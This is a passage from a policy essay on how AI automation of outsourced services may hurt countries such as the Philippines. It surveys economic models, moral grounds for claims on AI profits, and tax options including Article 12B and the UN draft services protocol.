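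Tax authorities expect such fees to match what unrelated companies would agree to, but few unrelated companies trade anything like a frontier model, so there is a lot of room to dispute the right fee. The United States also taxes companies at a lower rate on some of the foreign income they earn from technology they own at home, so a lab may prefer to report its profit in the United States. In either case, the Philippines usually has no right to tax the profit unless the supplier has a sufficient presence in the country.

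Even the US treasury may have to wait for its share, because American companies can use past losses to offset up to 80% of their taxable income in later years. The table is based on a supplier that pays tax on its whole profit, but a lab with tens of billions of dollars in past losses could pay much less for some time.

### How the world can gain while a country loses

The invented contract covers one firm's decision. Korinek and Stiglitz ask what happens to a whole country that relies on selling labour when companies everywhere find ways to use less of it. Their answer depends on the terms of trade, the price of what a country exports relative to the price of what it imports.

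In the model, a developing country has workers but no capital. It sells labour-intensive work to rich countries, which combine it with their own labour and capital to make consumer goods. World output is Y = K^α × L^(1−α), where K is the world's capital and L its labour. Owners of capital receive a share α of output and workers receive the rest. The wage, (1−α) × Y/L, is also the country's terms of trade, because it sells only labour and buys only consumer goods.

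A labour-saving technology raises α because machines take over some tasks. World output grows, which tends to raise wages, but workers receive a smaller share of it. Which effect is larger depends on the world's capital per worker, K/L. If K/L is below e^(1/(1−α)), wages fall and the country becomes poorer in absolute terms. Above that level, capital is so plentiful that the supply of labour limits output, and technology that makes better use of the capital raises wages.

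For example, suppose α is 0.40 and the world has 100 units of labour and 300 of capital, or three units of capital per unit of labour. An increase in α lowers wages if this ratio is below about 5.3. If a new technology raises α to 0.45, world output grows 5.6%, from 155.2 to 163.9, but total labour income falls 3.2%. The income of a country with a fifth of the world's labour and no capital falls from 18.6 to 18.0, while everyone else's rises from 136.6 to 145.9. The winners could compensate the country for its loss and still be much better off. With eight units of capital per unit of labour, the same technology would raise labour income by 1.7%.

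Everybody keeps working in this model, so the country's whole loss comes from lower pay for the same work. The invented contract leaves out that kind of loss. If the Manila centre had to cut its price by 10% to keep the remaining $400,000 of work, the Philippines would lose another $40,000 a year and the client would save that amount. An estimate based on missing jobs, like those in the previous section, would not count this loss.

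Real countries own some capital, which protects them. In the numerical example, a country loses from a small step in this direction only if it has less than about a quarter of the world's average capital per worker. Korinek and Stiglitz count skilled labour as a kind of capital, so India's software engineers may protect it more than call centres protect the Philippines. They will protect it only if AI doesn't replace them too, and AI now writes a great deal of software.

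Workers may also do better in the long run. Higher returns on capital lead people to invest more, and more capital per worker tends to raise wages. If labour and capital are the only inputs and the long-run interest rate doesn't change, workers eventually end up better off. If there is a third scarce input, such as land, its owners may take all of the gain and more. In any case, long-run gains do little to help a finance ministry pay for next year's imports.

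### Estimates of the gains by country

In *The Global Impact of AI*, International Monetary Fund economists Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) model how AI could affect output around the world. They start with the productivity gain that AI might bring over ten years and scale it by each region's exposure, preparedness and access. Exposure is the share of jobs in occupations that AI is likely to affect, preparedness covers infrastructure, skills and regulation, and access is the availability of chips, data and models. In the main scenarios, every region has full access. US productivity rises by 4.3% in the high case and 1.5% in the low case.

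| Region | Gain in GDP after ten years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, including Central Asia and Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

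Cerutti and colleagues represent restricted access to the technology by halving the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China. The effect on the United States then becomes more than three times the effect on low-income countries. Better preparation in poorer countries narrows the gap but does not close it.

Every region gains in these results, but this does not establish that claimant countries would benefit. The model gives regions with more exposed jobs a larger rise in productivity, so a country with many call centres would appear to gain a lot. The model has no explicit unemployment, and it does not represent an American client dropping a Manila contract. GDP also includes profits that foreign owners earn in a country, so residents' income could grow by less than GDP.

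In the model, AI raises productivity in rich countries' domestic services, such as health care and education. This makes those services cheaper relative to other goods and can weaken rich countries' currencies against those of poorer ones. If the dollar weakened, an outsourcing centre in Manila would get fewer pesos for each dollar it earned but would still have to pay its staff in pesos.

Other estimates also vary widely between countries. *AI meets trade*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, uses a model with trade links and estimates that AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person, depending on the country, or roughly 1% to 10% over ten years. The estimates cover OECD and G20 members, so they include India but not the Philippines. *Artificial intelligence and growth*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that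 many emerging economies gain less in the short run, partly because more of their production is in industries with little exposure to AI, so it too treats exposure as an advantage.

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) values the working time that AI already saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP, using records of how people in different countries use Anthropic's models rather than forecasts. In developing economies, almost all of the value comes from a small group of professionals. The $2.7 trillion is the labour cost of the time saved, and the benefit may go to the employer, the worker or the customer. In the invented contract, the AI's user is in the United States, so such a measure would presumably count the saving there and leave out the loss in Manila.

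*Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*, a Center for Global Development blog post that is part of a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) project, addresses outsourcing more directly but does not quantify gains by country. The post names the Philippines and India as countries whose outsourcing success AI could undermine, because cheap labour matters less when a service needs less labour. It adds that poorer countries have weaker safety nets and less money for retraining. It also describes ways AI could narrow the gap between countries, such as better crop yields for small farmers and better teaching in remote areas.

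### What claimant countries gain

A claimant country that counts only its lost contracts will overstate its loss, because its own firms, schools and hospitals can also benefit from AI. Open-weight models are especially helpful because a Philippine company can run one without paying a foreign lab, although it may still have to rent foreign computers. But the same models would also make it cheaper for an American client to replace a call centre.

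In the imaginary country of the previous section, AI eliminated 25,000 jobs. The country lost $503 million in exports and, after the workers found lower-paid jobs, $88 million in wages. Suppose its local firms now pay $50 million for foreign AI that saves them $150 million. Their $100 million gain exceeds the lost wages, though it goes to different people. The country's supply of dollars still shrinks, because it earns $503 million less from exports and spends another $50 million on imports.

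The $100 million is a gain for the country only if the time that AI frees goes into other useful work. If the $150 million used to be the wages of local bookkeepers who then find no other jobs, the bookkeepers lose $150 million while the firms gain $100 million, leaving the country $50 million worse off. Levy Yeyati studies this case, in which wages can fall no further and displaced workers drop out of paid work. Using a model with Brazil's economy as a reference, he finds that when foreign suppliers take more than about 15% of the saving, extending AI in local services lowers the value that the country adds, however cheap the AI is to run. People may still consume more when national income falls, because local services become cheaper. The 15% is a result of the model and not a description of Brazil, because nobody has measured the share that suppliers actually take.

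For exporters the equivalent threshold is about 66%, because an exporter that cuts its costs can sell more abroad and earn the dollars to pay for the AI. Claimant countries therefore have a reason to want their own outsourcing firms to buy the AI. If the Manila centre automated the same 60% of the work itself, it might charge the American client $700,000, pay the AI supplier $150,000 and keep $550,000, compared with the $400,000 it keeps when the client buys the AI. The client could get the same result for $550,000 by buying the AI directly, so the centre would have to earn the extra $150,000 by running the system better than the client could. The 30 jobs would still disappear, and if a foreign multinational owned the centre, some of the extra money would leave the country as profit.

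## Choosing the moral ground for a claim

In the invented contract, the American client saves $450,000 a year by giving most of the Manila centre's work to AI. A Philippine negotiator who asks for some of that money needs a reason why the Philippines should have it, and the choice of reason affects who pays, who receives the money and how much.

Three hypothetical people show how much the choice of moral ground matters. A Filipino agent loses her call-centre job to AI. A contractor paid a Kenyan annotator to label examples that a developer used to train the AI model. A Malawian farmer has never worked for an outsourcing firm or an AI company and is poorer than the other two.

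Much of the policy debate avoids choosing a moral ground by speaking of "benefit sharing", meaning efforts to widen international access to AI's gains. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object that "sharing" may mirror dependency and that "benefits" seems to deny that the profits are rooted in extraction. If the money is a gift, the giver can choose the amount and stop giving, whereas someone with a moral claim to it can object if it doesn't come.

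### The home country's claim to the profits

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) models when the US government could fund a large payment to every adult from AI income. It adds that a country's ability to tax a leading AI firm does not give it the sole legitimate claim to the firm's profits, which may depend on workers, users, data, public research, supply chains and natural resources in many countries. The paper thus rejects a reply that an American official might make, that only the United States may decide what to do with the profits because American companies earned them.

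This argument rules out exclusive ownership but does not establish how large any foreign share should be. Nayebi does not estimate what each contribution is worth, and many contributors have already been paid.

We can use the model to roughly estimate what a foreign claim would cost Americans. Its benchmark payment is $12,000 a year to each adult. If the government captured 33% of AI income, AI would have to become about 3.2 times as productive as today's automation to fund the payment. If a tenth of the captured money went abroad, the government would keep 29.7% of AI income, and AI would have to be about 3.5 times as productive as today's automation. The payment would still be possible, but Americans would have to wait for somewhat better AI.

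### Compensation for the lost job

The agent has the most direct claim. The client gained by switching to AI and made her worse off, and those who gain by making others worse off should compensate them. On this argument, the client would pay, or the US government would from its tax on the saving. At the industry's average wage, the agent earned about $8,800 a year. If her next job pays 60% as much, she loses about $3,500 a year. Compensating all 30 workers would cost about $106,000 a year, and the client would still be $344,000 better off before tax.

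The principle that those who gain should compensate those who lose is too broad, because losing a customer to a better competitor, such as a centre in India, is not ordinarily a wrong. Thomas Pogge argues in *Eradicating Systemic Poverty* that rich countries owe the global poor a great deal, but even he does not hold people responsible for the more distant effects of their economic decisions. He reasons that nobody can trace these effects because they mix with those of countless other decisions. The loss of one contract is easier to trace, but being traceable does not make it a wrong.

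In *Fairness in Practice* (2012), the philosopher Aaron James argues that fair trade requires compensation for the people trade harms. He proposes a "due care" principle to test which losses matter morally: trade must not leave anyone with worse life prospects than if their country had closed itself to trade around the time of their birth. Governments can meet this duty with social insurance, direct compensation or temporary trade barriers.

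The agent would probably get nothing under this test, because without trade she would never have had an American client. Christian Barry (2014), in *The regulation of harm in international trade*, makes the same objection using the example of a Mexican corn farmer. The farmer lived decently before the North American Free Trade Agreement and now struggles, but he would have been even poorer if Mexico had been closed to trade. He seems to have a good complaint, yet he gets no compensation under due care.

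Barry also doubts that anyone can work out how a particular person would have lived in a closed economy. In *Critical Fairness in Practice*, Risse and Wollner (2013) doubt that this benchmark can determine how to divide the gains of trade. James would presume harm when it is uncertain how a person would have lived. Since this is nearly always uncertain, governments could owe compensation to almost everyone.

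### The comparison with offshoring

When American companies moved call centres to Manila, American agents lost their jobs and the Philippines did not compensate them. An American negotiator could fairly ask why the United States should compensate the Philippines now that Filipinos are losing that work to AI.

One answer is that displaced workers should seek help from their own government. Risse (2007) similarly argues that industries facing cheaper foreign products because of oppression or lower social standards abroad may insist that their own government help them compete. James's due care principle also relies largely on national social insurance. If the Philippines accepts this answer, however, it has no claim against the United States.

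A better answer is that when work moved to Manila, the saving stayed in the United States, so the US government could tax it to help the Americans who had lost their jobs. The Philippine government has no such saving to tax now that AI is replacing that work.

Another difference is that offshoring moved work to poorer people, while AI moves income from the Philippines to a richer country. James argues that privileged people cannot reasonably object to a loss that significantly benefits people who are less well off. Barry agrees but thinks this is a principle of distributive justice, separate from due care. If he is right, the Filipino agent has a stronger claim than the American worker because her income is lower, and her claim is no longer purely one for compensation for harm.

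Compensating displaced workers could also hurt poor consumers. Lower prices benefit the client's customers, some of whom may be poor. The Malawian farmer might pay less for phone service because AI has made customer support cheaper. If the phone company raised its prices to compensate a displaced agent, the farmer would be paying someone richer than himself. The American client could compensate the workers without raising prices, because its shareholders keep enough of the saving to cover the $106,000 needed.

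### Disappointed expectations

The agent could instead compare her position with the one she had before the client switched to AI. James gives special weight to such losses, although Barry points out that they fit poorly with the closed-economy benchmark.

A change for the worse is a stronger ground for a claim if someone encouraged her to rely on the job. The argument is that she reasonably planned her life around a promise or policy, and whoever made it changed course without enough warning, so they should cover the cost of her reliance. Six months' pay in place of notice would be about $4,400, and she might also claim the cost of retraining. By comparison, compensation for $3,500 of lost pay every year for 20 years would be $70,000.

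The payer might well be Philippine, because the Philippine government promoted the industry with tax breaks and the agent's employer may have promised her a career. An American client would owe something if it had promised to keep the contract for longer than it did. The US government could also bear some responsibility if it encouraged offshoring and then penalised it, as some recent bills would.

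A claim based on disappointed expectations is limited because usually nobody promised the job would last. Clients sign contracts that end, and the industry association's old target of 2.5 million workers was a plan that gave no particular graduate a right to a job. A client can also reply that everyone in the business knew technology might change it, which seems right in most cases. Disappointed expectations can therefore justify notice and help with the transition, but hardly a permanent share of AI profits.

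This ground also gives little support to people who never get hired. A graduate who studied for a call-centre career may have relied on the industry's growth, but she has no employer or contract to point to. On this ground, the annotator has a claim if someone promised him continuing work, and the farmer has none.

### Fair terms among trading partners

James's other principles are that trading countries should share the gains from trade equally, unless developing countries gain even more, and that each country should then share its part equally among its citizens. According to a review of *Fairness in Practice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, his reasons are that trading countries have equal status and the same interest in gaining, and that none has a prior right to particular gains. If trade added $90 billion to one country's income and $30 billion to that of another country of the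 same size, an equal division would give each $60 billion. The government of the first country would have to accept different trade rules or pay the second country $30 billion.

The philosopher Brian Barry had earlier denied that trade alone creates duties of fair play. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), he argued that prehistoric trade in pottery and weapons did not make the traders members of one cooperative enterprise. James replies that modern trade is a continuing practice that governments coordinate through shared institutions. This seems true of today's trade in services, which depends on agreements about markets, payments and intellectual property.

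AI creates a harder problem for the argument because the gain in the invented contract appears when trade stops and the American client replaces an imported service with one bought at home. James subtracts whatever a country would have gained in a closed economy, and the United States could presumably have developed some AI without trade. A claimant country would therefore have to show how much of AI's value depends on foreign chips, workers and customers. If it succeeded, its citizens would share the money equally, so the agent would receive no more than any other Filipino. The farmer would also receive a share, because Malawi trades too.

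Risse and Wollner reject equal division. In *Three Images of Trade* they argue that exploitation should be the central concern, and in *On Trade Justice* they apply this idea to firms' wages, relocation decisions and dealings with subcontractors. They hold that terms are exploitative when one party uses its power to impose them and the benefits don't reflect each party's contributions and costs. The firm or government that imposed the terms would owe the difference.

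Cassee (2021), in *Trade, Exploitation, and the Problem of Unequal Opportunity Costs*, writes one version of their standard as b − c ∝ p, meaning that each party's benefit b minus its costs c should be proportional to its contribution p. Suppose two partners contribute equally to a venture worth eight units, and each could make one unit alone. By this standard, each should get four. If one partner then receives another offer worth three units, and giving up that offer counts as a cost, that partner's fair share rises to five and the other's falls to three.

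A client that can switch to AI is like the partner with the new offer. As AI improves, the client can claim a larger share of the contract's value without breaking the rule. If the offer were worth seven units, the other partner's fair share would be one unit, the same as it could make alone. If the offer were any better, the cooperation would end, leaving nothing to divide.

Cassee finds it implausible that the same terms could stop being exploitative just because the stronger party has gained an alternative. One solution is to calculate fair shares as if both parties had equally good alternatives, which brings the division back to four each. But fairness in trade then depends on how wealth should be distributed more generally. Either way, the rule helps people who are still working on imposed terms, such as a badly paid annotator, more than it helps an agent whose contract has ended.

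### Payment for helping to train the models

The annotator can also claim a share because his labels made the model better. This claim rests on the principle that people who help to create something valuable should receive a fair part of its value. The agent can make a similar claim if the developer trained the model on recordings of her calls. In both cases, the developer would pay.

The payment per person depends heavily on how many people count as contributors. If a 1% levy on Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue raised $270 million a quarter, a million annotators would each get $270 a quarter. If the contributors also included a billion people whose writing, pictures or recordings were used in training, each would get about 27 cents. Both headcounts are invented, but any broad definition of a contributor leads to very small payments.

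The annotator sold his work for a wage, and that settles his claim only if the terms were fair. If they were, he has no more claim to the developer's profits than a bricklayer has to the rent from a house she helped to build, even if the house becomes very valuable. If the contractor could impose low pay because the annotator had no better option, Risse and Wollner's account may support a claim to the missing pay. That would be a one-off debt for past work, and the developer's later profits would matter only as evidence of what the work was worth.

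The agent's case is different because her employer paid her to help customers. She may not have known that her calls would train a replacement, let alone agreed to it. Even if her employer or the client owns the recordings, she may not have received a fair return for this second use of her work. She would still have to show that the developer used the recordings, but she would not need to estimate how many jobs AI had displaced. Her claim would hold even if she kept her job.

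### A common inheritance of knowledge

AI developers also rely on work by people who are long dead. Languages, mathematics and centuries of science went into the models, and Nayebi includes public research and "knowledge commons" among the sources of AI's value. One can argue that if no living person earned this inheritance, no company should keep all the profit from it. On this view, companies that earn rents from AI would pay, and everyone in the world would have an equal claim.

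NVIDIA's profits give a sense of how much each person might receive. At its latest quarterly rate, the chipmaker's operating income is about $310 billion a year, or roughly $38 for each person in the world. No government is likely to take all of it, and some of it is a normal return on investment. A tenth would provide less than $4 a person each year. The agent, the annotator and the farmer would all receive the same sum, although it would mean the most to the farmer.

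The weak point of this argument is that using knowledge does not use it up. The philosopher John Locke thought people could take natural resources for themselves if they left "enough, and as good" for others. A lab that trains a model on a physics textbook leaves the textbook as good as before. Call centres also use language and mathematics without paying anyone for them.

A supporter could reply that even if knowledge is free, the chips, electricity and capital that turn it into a frontier model are scarce. This supports a claim on rents from scarcity, which is narrower than a claim on everything AI produces. It may also be better to share the inherited knowledge itself. James argues that fair trade requires letting developing countries use many patented ideas freely, and one could extend his argument to AI models. Free access would help a Philippine software firm more than a farmer without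 a computer, so it would not replace cash for everyone.

### A share in natural resources

A claim to compensation is easier to justify for oil and minerals than for knowledge, because using them leaves less for others. Pogge argues that everyone has a stake in these resources, that the affluent use far more than the poor, and that the poor receive no compensation for their exclusion. Under his proposed Global Resources Dividend, countries would share a small part of the value of the resources they choose to use or sell.

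The countries where companies extract the resources would pay first, but consumers would bear most of the cost through higher prices. Pogge calculates that a charge of $2 a barrel on crude oil would add about five cents to the price of a gallon of petrol. He initially sets the whole dividend at 1% of world income, which he treats as a maximum. That would have been more than $450 billion in 2005, over four times that year's official development aid. The money would go towards ensuring that everyone can meet their basic needs.

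In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, Pogge (1994) gives an earlier version with a simple payment rule. Governments of the poorest societies would receive money according to their income per person and population. If a government misused the money, UN agencies or charities could spend it in that country instead. The farmer would have a strong claim under either version, while the agent would have one only if losing her job left her very poor.

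The American philosopher John Rawls held that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions, which would make a dividend on resources seem irrelevant. Pogge replies that international rules help shape those institutions. Until fairly recently, most rich countries allowed their companies to bribe foreign officials, and some let them deduct the bribes from their taxes. International rules also let whoever holds power in a country borrow in its name and sell its resources.

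Even if Pogge is right, his dividend would collect little of AI's profit. A data centre would pay it through higher prices for energy and materials, as a steelworks would. NVIDIA would pay in proportion to the resources used in its chips, and those resources account for only part of the chips' price.

Charles Beitz based a broader claim on economic interdependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he extended Rawls's "difference principle", which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group, from a single country to the whole world. Richer countries would then have to accept whatever global rules did most for the world's worst-off people. This claim would cover AI profits as well as oil, and it has no fixed limit such as 1% of income. Because it favors the worst-off, it would again put the farmer before the agent.

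### Need and the limits of duty across borders

The simplest argument for paying the farmer is that he is very poor and others can help him at little cost to themselves. Anyone who can afford to help would pay until the farmer could meet his basic needs. The agent would have a claim only if she could not meet her own basic needs, and the annotator's claim would depend on his income, whatever he had done for the model.

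This argument survives the best-known objections to global redistribution. Rawls rejected a global difference principle but accepted a duty to help societies that lack the means to build decent institutions. The duty ends once they have those institutions, even if they remain much poorer than others. Training or advice may fulfil it better than cash. He thought that every country must respect human rights, including the right to a minimum standard of living. On his view, a country with sound institutions could lose its entire outsourcing industry without gaining a claim on the United States, unless the loss threatened those institutions or that minimum.

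Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, argues that people owe each other distributive justice only if they share a state, because a state coerces its citizens and acts in their name. People in different states still have humanitarian duties to relieve extreme suffering and protect basic rights. These duties could help the farmer but would give nothing to a call-centre agent who moved to a lower-paid shop job.

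Pogge replies to Rawls that nationality is as arbitrary as sex or skin colour. He asks how Americans can justify to Mexicans having much better life prospects because they were born on the other side of a line. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel's reply to Nagel's account of coercion. They argue that countries cannot realistically leave the World Trade Organization, so its rules also coerce people. Defenders of Nagel can answer that trade rules control much less of people's lives than a state does.

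Even if duties of distributive justice cross borders, they would not do much for call-centre workers. They would apply first to the people who are worst off, most of whom have never worked in a call centre. The poorest countries sell few outsourced services, so they would receive little from compensation for lost contracts.

The main objection to basing the claim on need is that need has nothing to do with AI. The farmer would have the same claim on the profits of a bank or an oil company. A supporter can accept this and argue that AI rents are a good source of money because they are windfalls. A claim based on need also does not depend on the disputed evidence about displacement. But Pogge warns that many people treat duties to help as optional. He therefore tries to show that rich countries help to cause poverty through the rules they impose, which would make ending it a matter of justice.

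### Which grounds favour whom

| Ground | Who would pay | Filipino agent | Kenyan annotator | Malawian farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for harm | The client, or the government that taxes its saving | Lost wages | Lost wages, if AI also takes his job | Nothing |
| Disappointed expectations | Whoever encouraged the worker to rely on the job | Notice and retraining | The same, if someone promised him work | Nothing |
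| Equal gains from trade | Countries that gain most | A citizen's share | A citizen's share | A citizen's share |
| Freedom from exploitation | The firm or government that imposed the terms | Any underpayment while she worked | Any underpayment | Nothing |
| Contribution to training | AI developers | A share, if they used her calls | A share | Little or nothing |
| Common knowledge | Companies that earn AI rents | An equal share | An equal share | An equal share |
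| Natural resources | Countries that extract them, and consumers | Only if very poor | Only if very poor | A strong claim |
| Need | Anyone who can afford it | Only if very poor | Only if very poor | A strong claim |

Pogge hoped that people with different philosophies could support the same dividend, because each philosophy gave them a reason to reduce severe poverty. Campaigners for AI payments could try to build a similar coalition, whose members might well agree to tax AI rents but would find it harder to agree on who should receive the money. A negotiator who argues from need has the more secure moral case, but would have to accept that much of the money should go to countries that never had an outsourcing industry. The agent has a better case if she asks for temporary help, and much of that request should go to her own government and employer.

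## Taxing AI payments in the customer's country

A country can tax the AI that its residents buy without having to prove a moral claim to a share of AI gains. For example, the Philippine government can tax a Manila bank's subscription to an American model as it taxes other purchases. Several governments already tax foreign digital companies this way, and countries are negotiating a UN treaty that would widen their right to do so.

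### Four taxes on the same purchase

A withholding tax, which the customer deducts from each payment, works well when the customer is a business, because the government can refuse to treat the payment as a business expense until it receives the tax. It works badly when the customer is a student who pays $20 a month by card.

Under a digital services tax, the supplier reports its revenue and pays the tax itself. Britain introduced one at 2% in 2020. One argument for such taxes, which Wossnig (2026) notes in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, is that companies can move revenue abroad less easily than profit. Tax lawyers call both of these gross-basis taxes because they make no allowance for the supplier's costs.

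Value-added tax (VAT) is a percentage that customers pay on top of the price. Businesses can usually reclaim the VAT on their purchases, so the tax falls on final consumers, whether the supplier is local or foreign. VAT systems already have rules for services from abroad, as the University of Nairobi's Committee on Fiscal Studies points out in *Key Issues in UNFCITC Protocol I* (2025). The Philippines has charged its 12% VAT on foreign digital services since June 2025.

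The remaining option is to tax the supplier's profit. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office. Article 12B of the UN Model, a template for treaties between two countries, removes that condition for automated digital services. The two countries agree on a maximum withholding rate, and the template also provides a method for taxing net profit. According to ICTD, a tax research centre, the taxable profit under this method is 30% of the company's local revenue multiplied by its profit margin. If the company belongs to a multinational group, the formula uses the group's margin.

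### A case with $200 million of sales

Suppose an American AI company sells $200 million of subscriptions a year in a claimant country, and its group has a profit margin of 20%. At that margin, the sales produce $40 million of profit. Article 12B assigns 30% of that profit, or $12 million, to the claimant country, which collects $3 million at its 25% corporate tax rate.

The table compares this with the other taxes. The 5% withholding rate is the maximum that Latif (2026) proposed for automated digital services in *Submission Related to Workstream 1*. The VAT row assumes that business customers make half of the purchases and reclaim the tax.

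| Tax | Revenue at a 20% margin | Revenue at zero profit |
|---|---|---|
| 12% VAT | $12 million | $12 million |
| 5% withholding tax | $10 million | $10 million |
| 3% digital services tax | $6 million | $6 million |
| Article 12B at a 25% rate | $3 million | $0 |

Article 12B would raise as much as the digital services tax only if the group's margin were 40%, and as much as the withholding tax only if it were about 67%. NVIDIA has a margin that high, but no frontier lab comes close. If the supplier can choose between the withholding tax and the net method, it will choose the net method whenever the margin is below about 67%, and the country will collect $3 million instead of $10 million.

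The zero-profit column is more realistic for now, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have operating losses. Google would probably still owe tax on its AI subscriptions under article 12B, because its profits from search advertising would raise the margin in the formula. A country that relies on the net method is therefore counting on the labs becoming very profitable later.

### Who bears the tax

The company that sends the tax to the tax authority may recover the money from someone else. Some contracts have a "gross-up" clause, which guarantees the supplier a fixed amount after tax. To leave the supplier with $200 million after a 5% withholding tax, customers would have to pay $210.5 million, including the whole $10.5 million tax. The National Foreign Trade Council, an association of American multinationals, gives this as a reason to oppose such taxes in its *NFTC Comments on the Co-Lead's Draft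 Protocol on the Taxation of Income* (2026).

Without such a clause, the outcome depends on the supplier's costs and competitors. If serving another customer costs almost nothing, as with ordinary software, the most profitable price before a 5% tax on revenue is still the most profitable after the tax, so the supplier has little reason to charge more. But AI suppliers pay for computing each time a customer uses the model. A tax on revenue makes those costs harder to cover, so suppliers are more likely to raise prices. A tax on net profit affects prices less because suppliers can deduct their computing costs.

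The supplier's home government can also bear some of the tax. Many countries let companies subtract foreign tax from the tax they owe at home, which is called a foreign tax credit. In the $200 million case, the supplier would owe the United States 21% of its $40 million profit, or $8.4 million. If the US government credited the $10 million withholding tax up to that amount, it would lose $8.4 million in revenue and the supplier would pay only the remaining $1.6 million. Most of the money would then move from the US government to the government of the customer's country, as many advocates of sharing AI gains want.

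The supplier often can't get a credit against its home tax for the tax it pays in the customer's country. The National Foreign Trade Council says the United States gives no credit for taxes other than income taxes, which rules out most digital services taxes. According to ICTD, most major exporting countries also give no credit for taxes on remote services unless a treaty requires it. A supplier that makes a loss owes no home tax for a credit to reduce.

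So the taxes that raise the most money today are the ones local customers are most likely to pay. A finance ministry may still want the revenue, but it would be wrong to describe all of it as a share of the labs' profits. The council also cites an Oxford Economics study of a similar UN provision. The study concluded that lost trade, investment and growth would cancel out the revenue for developing countries. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, commissioned the study, and the conclusion depends on how strongly trade responds to a small tax. Even so, a country that wants its outsourcing firms to adopt AI has a reason to keep the rate low.

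### The UN draft protocol

A country can introduce VAT or a digital services tax by itself, but a treaty may prevent it from taxing a foreign company's income. The UN negotiations are partly about removing that obstacle. They cover a Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation and two protocols, one on cross-border services. The UN published the first full draft of the services protocol on 20 July 2026.

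The draft covers fees for services in general, automated digital services and insurance premiums, according to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026). The source country could tax each type of income up to a maximum rate, even if the supplier had no office there, and the supplier's residence country could tax it too.

An automated digital service is one that a company supplies over a network with minimal human involvement. The draft's examples include search engines and cloud computing. An AI subscription would probably qualify, but a service in which staff check the AI's work might count as an ordinary service with a different tax rate. Developing countries asked in August for the text to name AI services, according to PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026).

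The maximum rates are still blank. ICTD notes that countries could agree on common rates later in the talks or leave each pair of countries to negotiate its own. In a two-country negotiation, a small country may have little leverage with the home country of a large technology company.

For all three kinds of income, the supplier could choose to pay tax on its net profit instead. The draft replaces article 12B's 30% with "a reasonable allocation" of profit that takes into account the country's share of the company's revenue. If a tax authority allocated profit strictly by revenue, the country in the $200 million case could tax the full $40 million and collect $10 million. With article 12B's 30%, it would collect $3 million. Both allocations might count as reasonable, so disputes seem likely.

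ICTD also found two ways companies could exploit the net option. The draft does not refer to the whole group's profit, so a group could sell through a subsidiary that keeps very little profit. With a 2% margin, that subsidiary would earn $4 million on its $200 million of sales, and even if all of that profit were allocated to the customer's country, the tax would be only $1 million. A company might also station a few employees in the country and argue that the country could tax only the income those employees earned for it. ICTD doubts that the drafters intended this. Tax Justice Network has asked for more work on formulas for dividing profit.

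The protocol covers digital services taxes but not VAT, so a country that joins would have to keep its digital services tax below the agreed maximum. In return, the supplier's home country would have to credit the tax, which makes local customers less likely to end up paying it. This trade-off could be good for a country whose suppliers are mostly in other member countries, but it would be poor for one that gets most of its AI from a non-member.

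### Overlapping claims

More than one country could claim the right to tax the same payment. For general services, the tests range from where the supplier does the work to where the payer deducts the cost. For automated digital services, they also include where the end users are and where their data comes from.

Suppose a Singapore bank buys a $10 million AI system for its staff in Manila, who use it to answer questions from customers in Indonesia. Singapore could claim the tax because the buyer is based there, the Philippines because the users are there, and Indonesia because the data comes from there. If all three charged 5% of the price, they would take $1.5 million of the $2 million that a supplier with a 20% margin would earn before tax.

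The draft appears to rank these tests, but ICTD doubts that the wording would prevent overlapping claims. ICTD suggests borrowing from the detailed rules for Amount A, an OECD plan to give customers' countries part of the largest multinationals' profits. The National Foreign Trade Council says suppliers often lack the information to apply the tests, and asks for an exemption for small and one-off sales.

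The council also found that payments that count as royalties fall outside the article on automated digital services, but no other article covers them. They would therefore fall into the general category of service fees, perhaps at a different rate. This could affect AI companies, because a business that pays to use a model may be buying a service, a licence or both.

### Existing treaties and the missing Americans

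The most important gap concerns existing tax treaties. ICTD calculated the share of services imports that these treaties cover for each country income group. The total share counts every dollar of imports equally, while the average share counts every country equally.

| Income group | Total share of services imports | Average share per country |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 11% | 12% |
| Lower middle income | 76% | 35% |
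| Upper middle income | 78% | 42% |
| High income | 83% | 59% |
| All countries | 81% | 43% |

If the protocol applied only between countries without a tax treaty, it would exclude about 81% of services imports. Low-income countries could still benefit, because treaties cover only 11% of theirs. But those countries can already tax most of their services imports as they like, so a maximum rate could be a new restriction. The protocol would do more for countries whose treaties now stop them from taxing foreign suppliers, provided it could change those treaties.

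At talks in New York in August, the African Group and India wanted the core rules to apply to every country that joins, according to PwC, while many European countries wanted to choose which of their treaties would change. China also wanted flexibility. In *Inputs on Workstream II on Taxation of Services* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, opposes any opt-outs from the main taxing articles. SAIIA's *The UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation Protocols* (2026) recommends that the protocol automatically override conflicting treaties, or that its members set up a fast way to amend them.

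Some countries objected to the taxes themselves. Italy argued, according to a machine-made transcript from the United Nations (2026), that the location of the payer or consumer may be "a distorted indicator of value creation". The Dutch delegate said that the Netherlands could not make a multilateral commitment while the talks were heading towards gross withholding taxes. The co-lead responsible for the text told delegates that a draft that nobody likes is probably the best kind.

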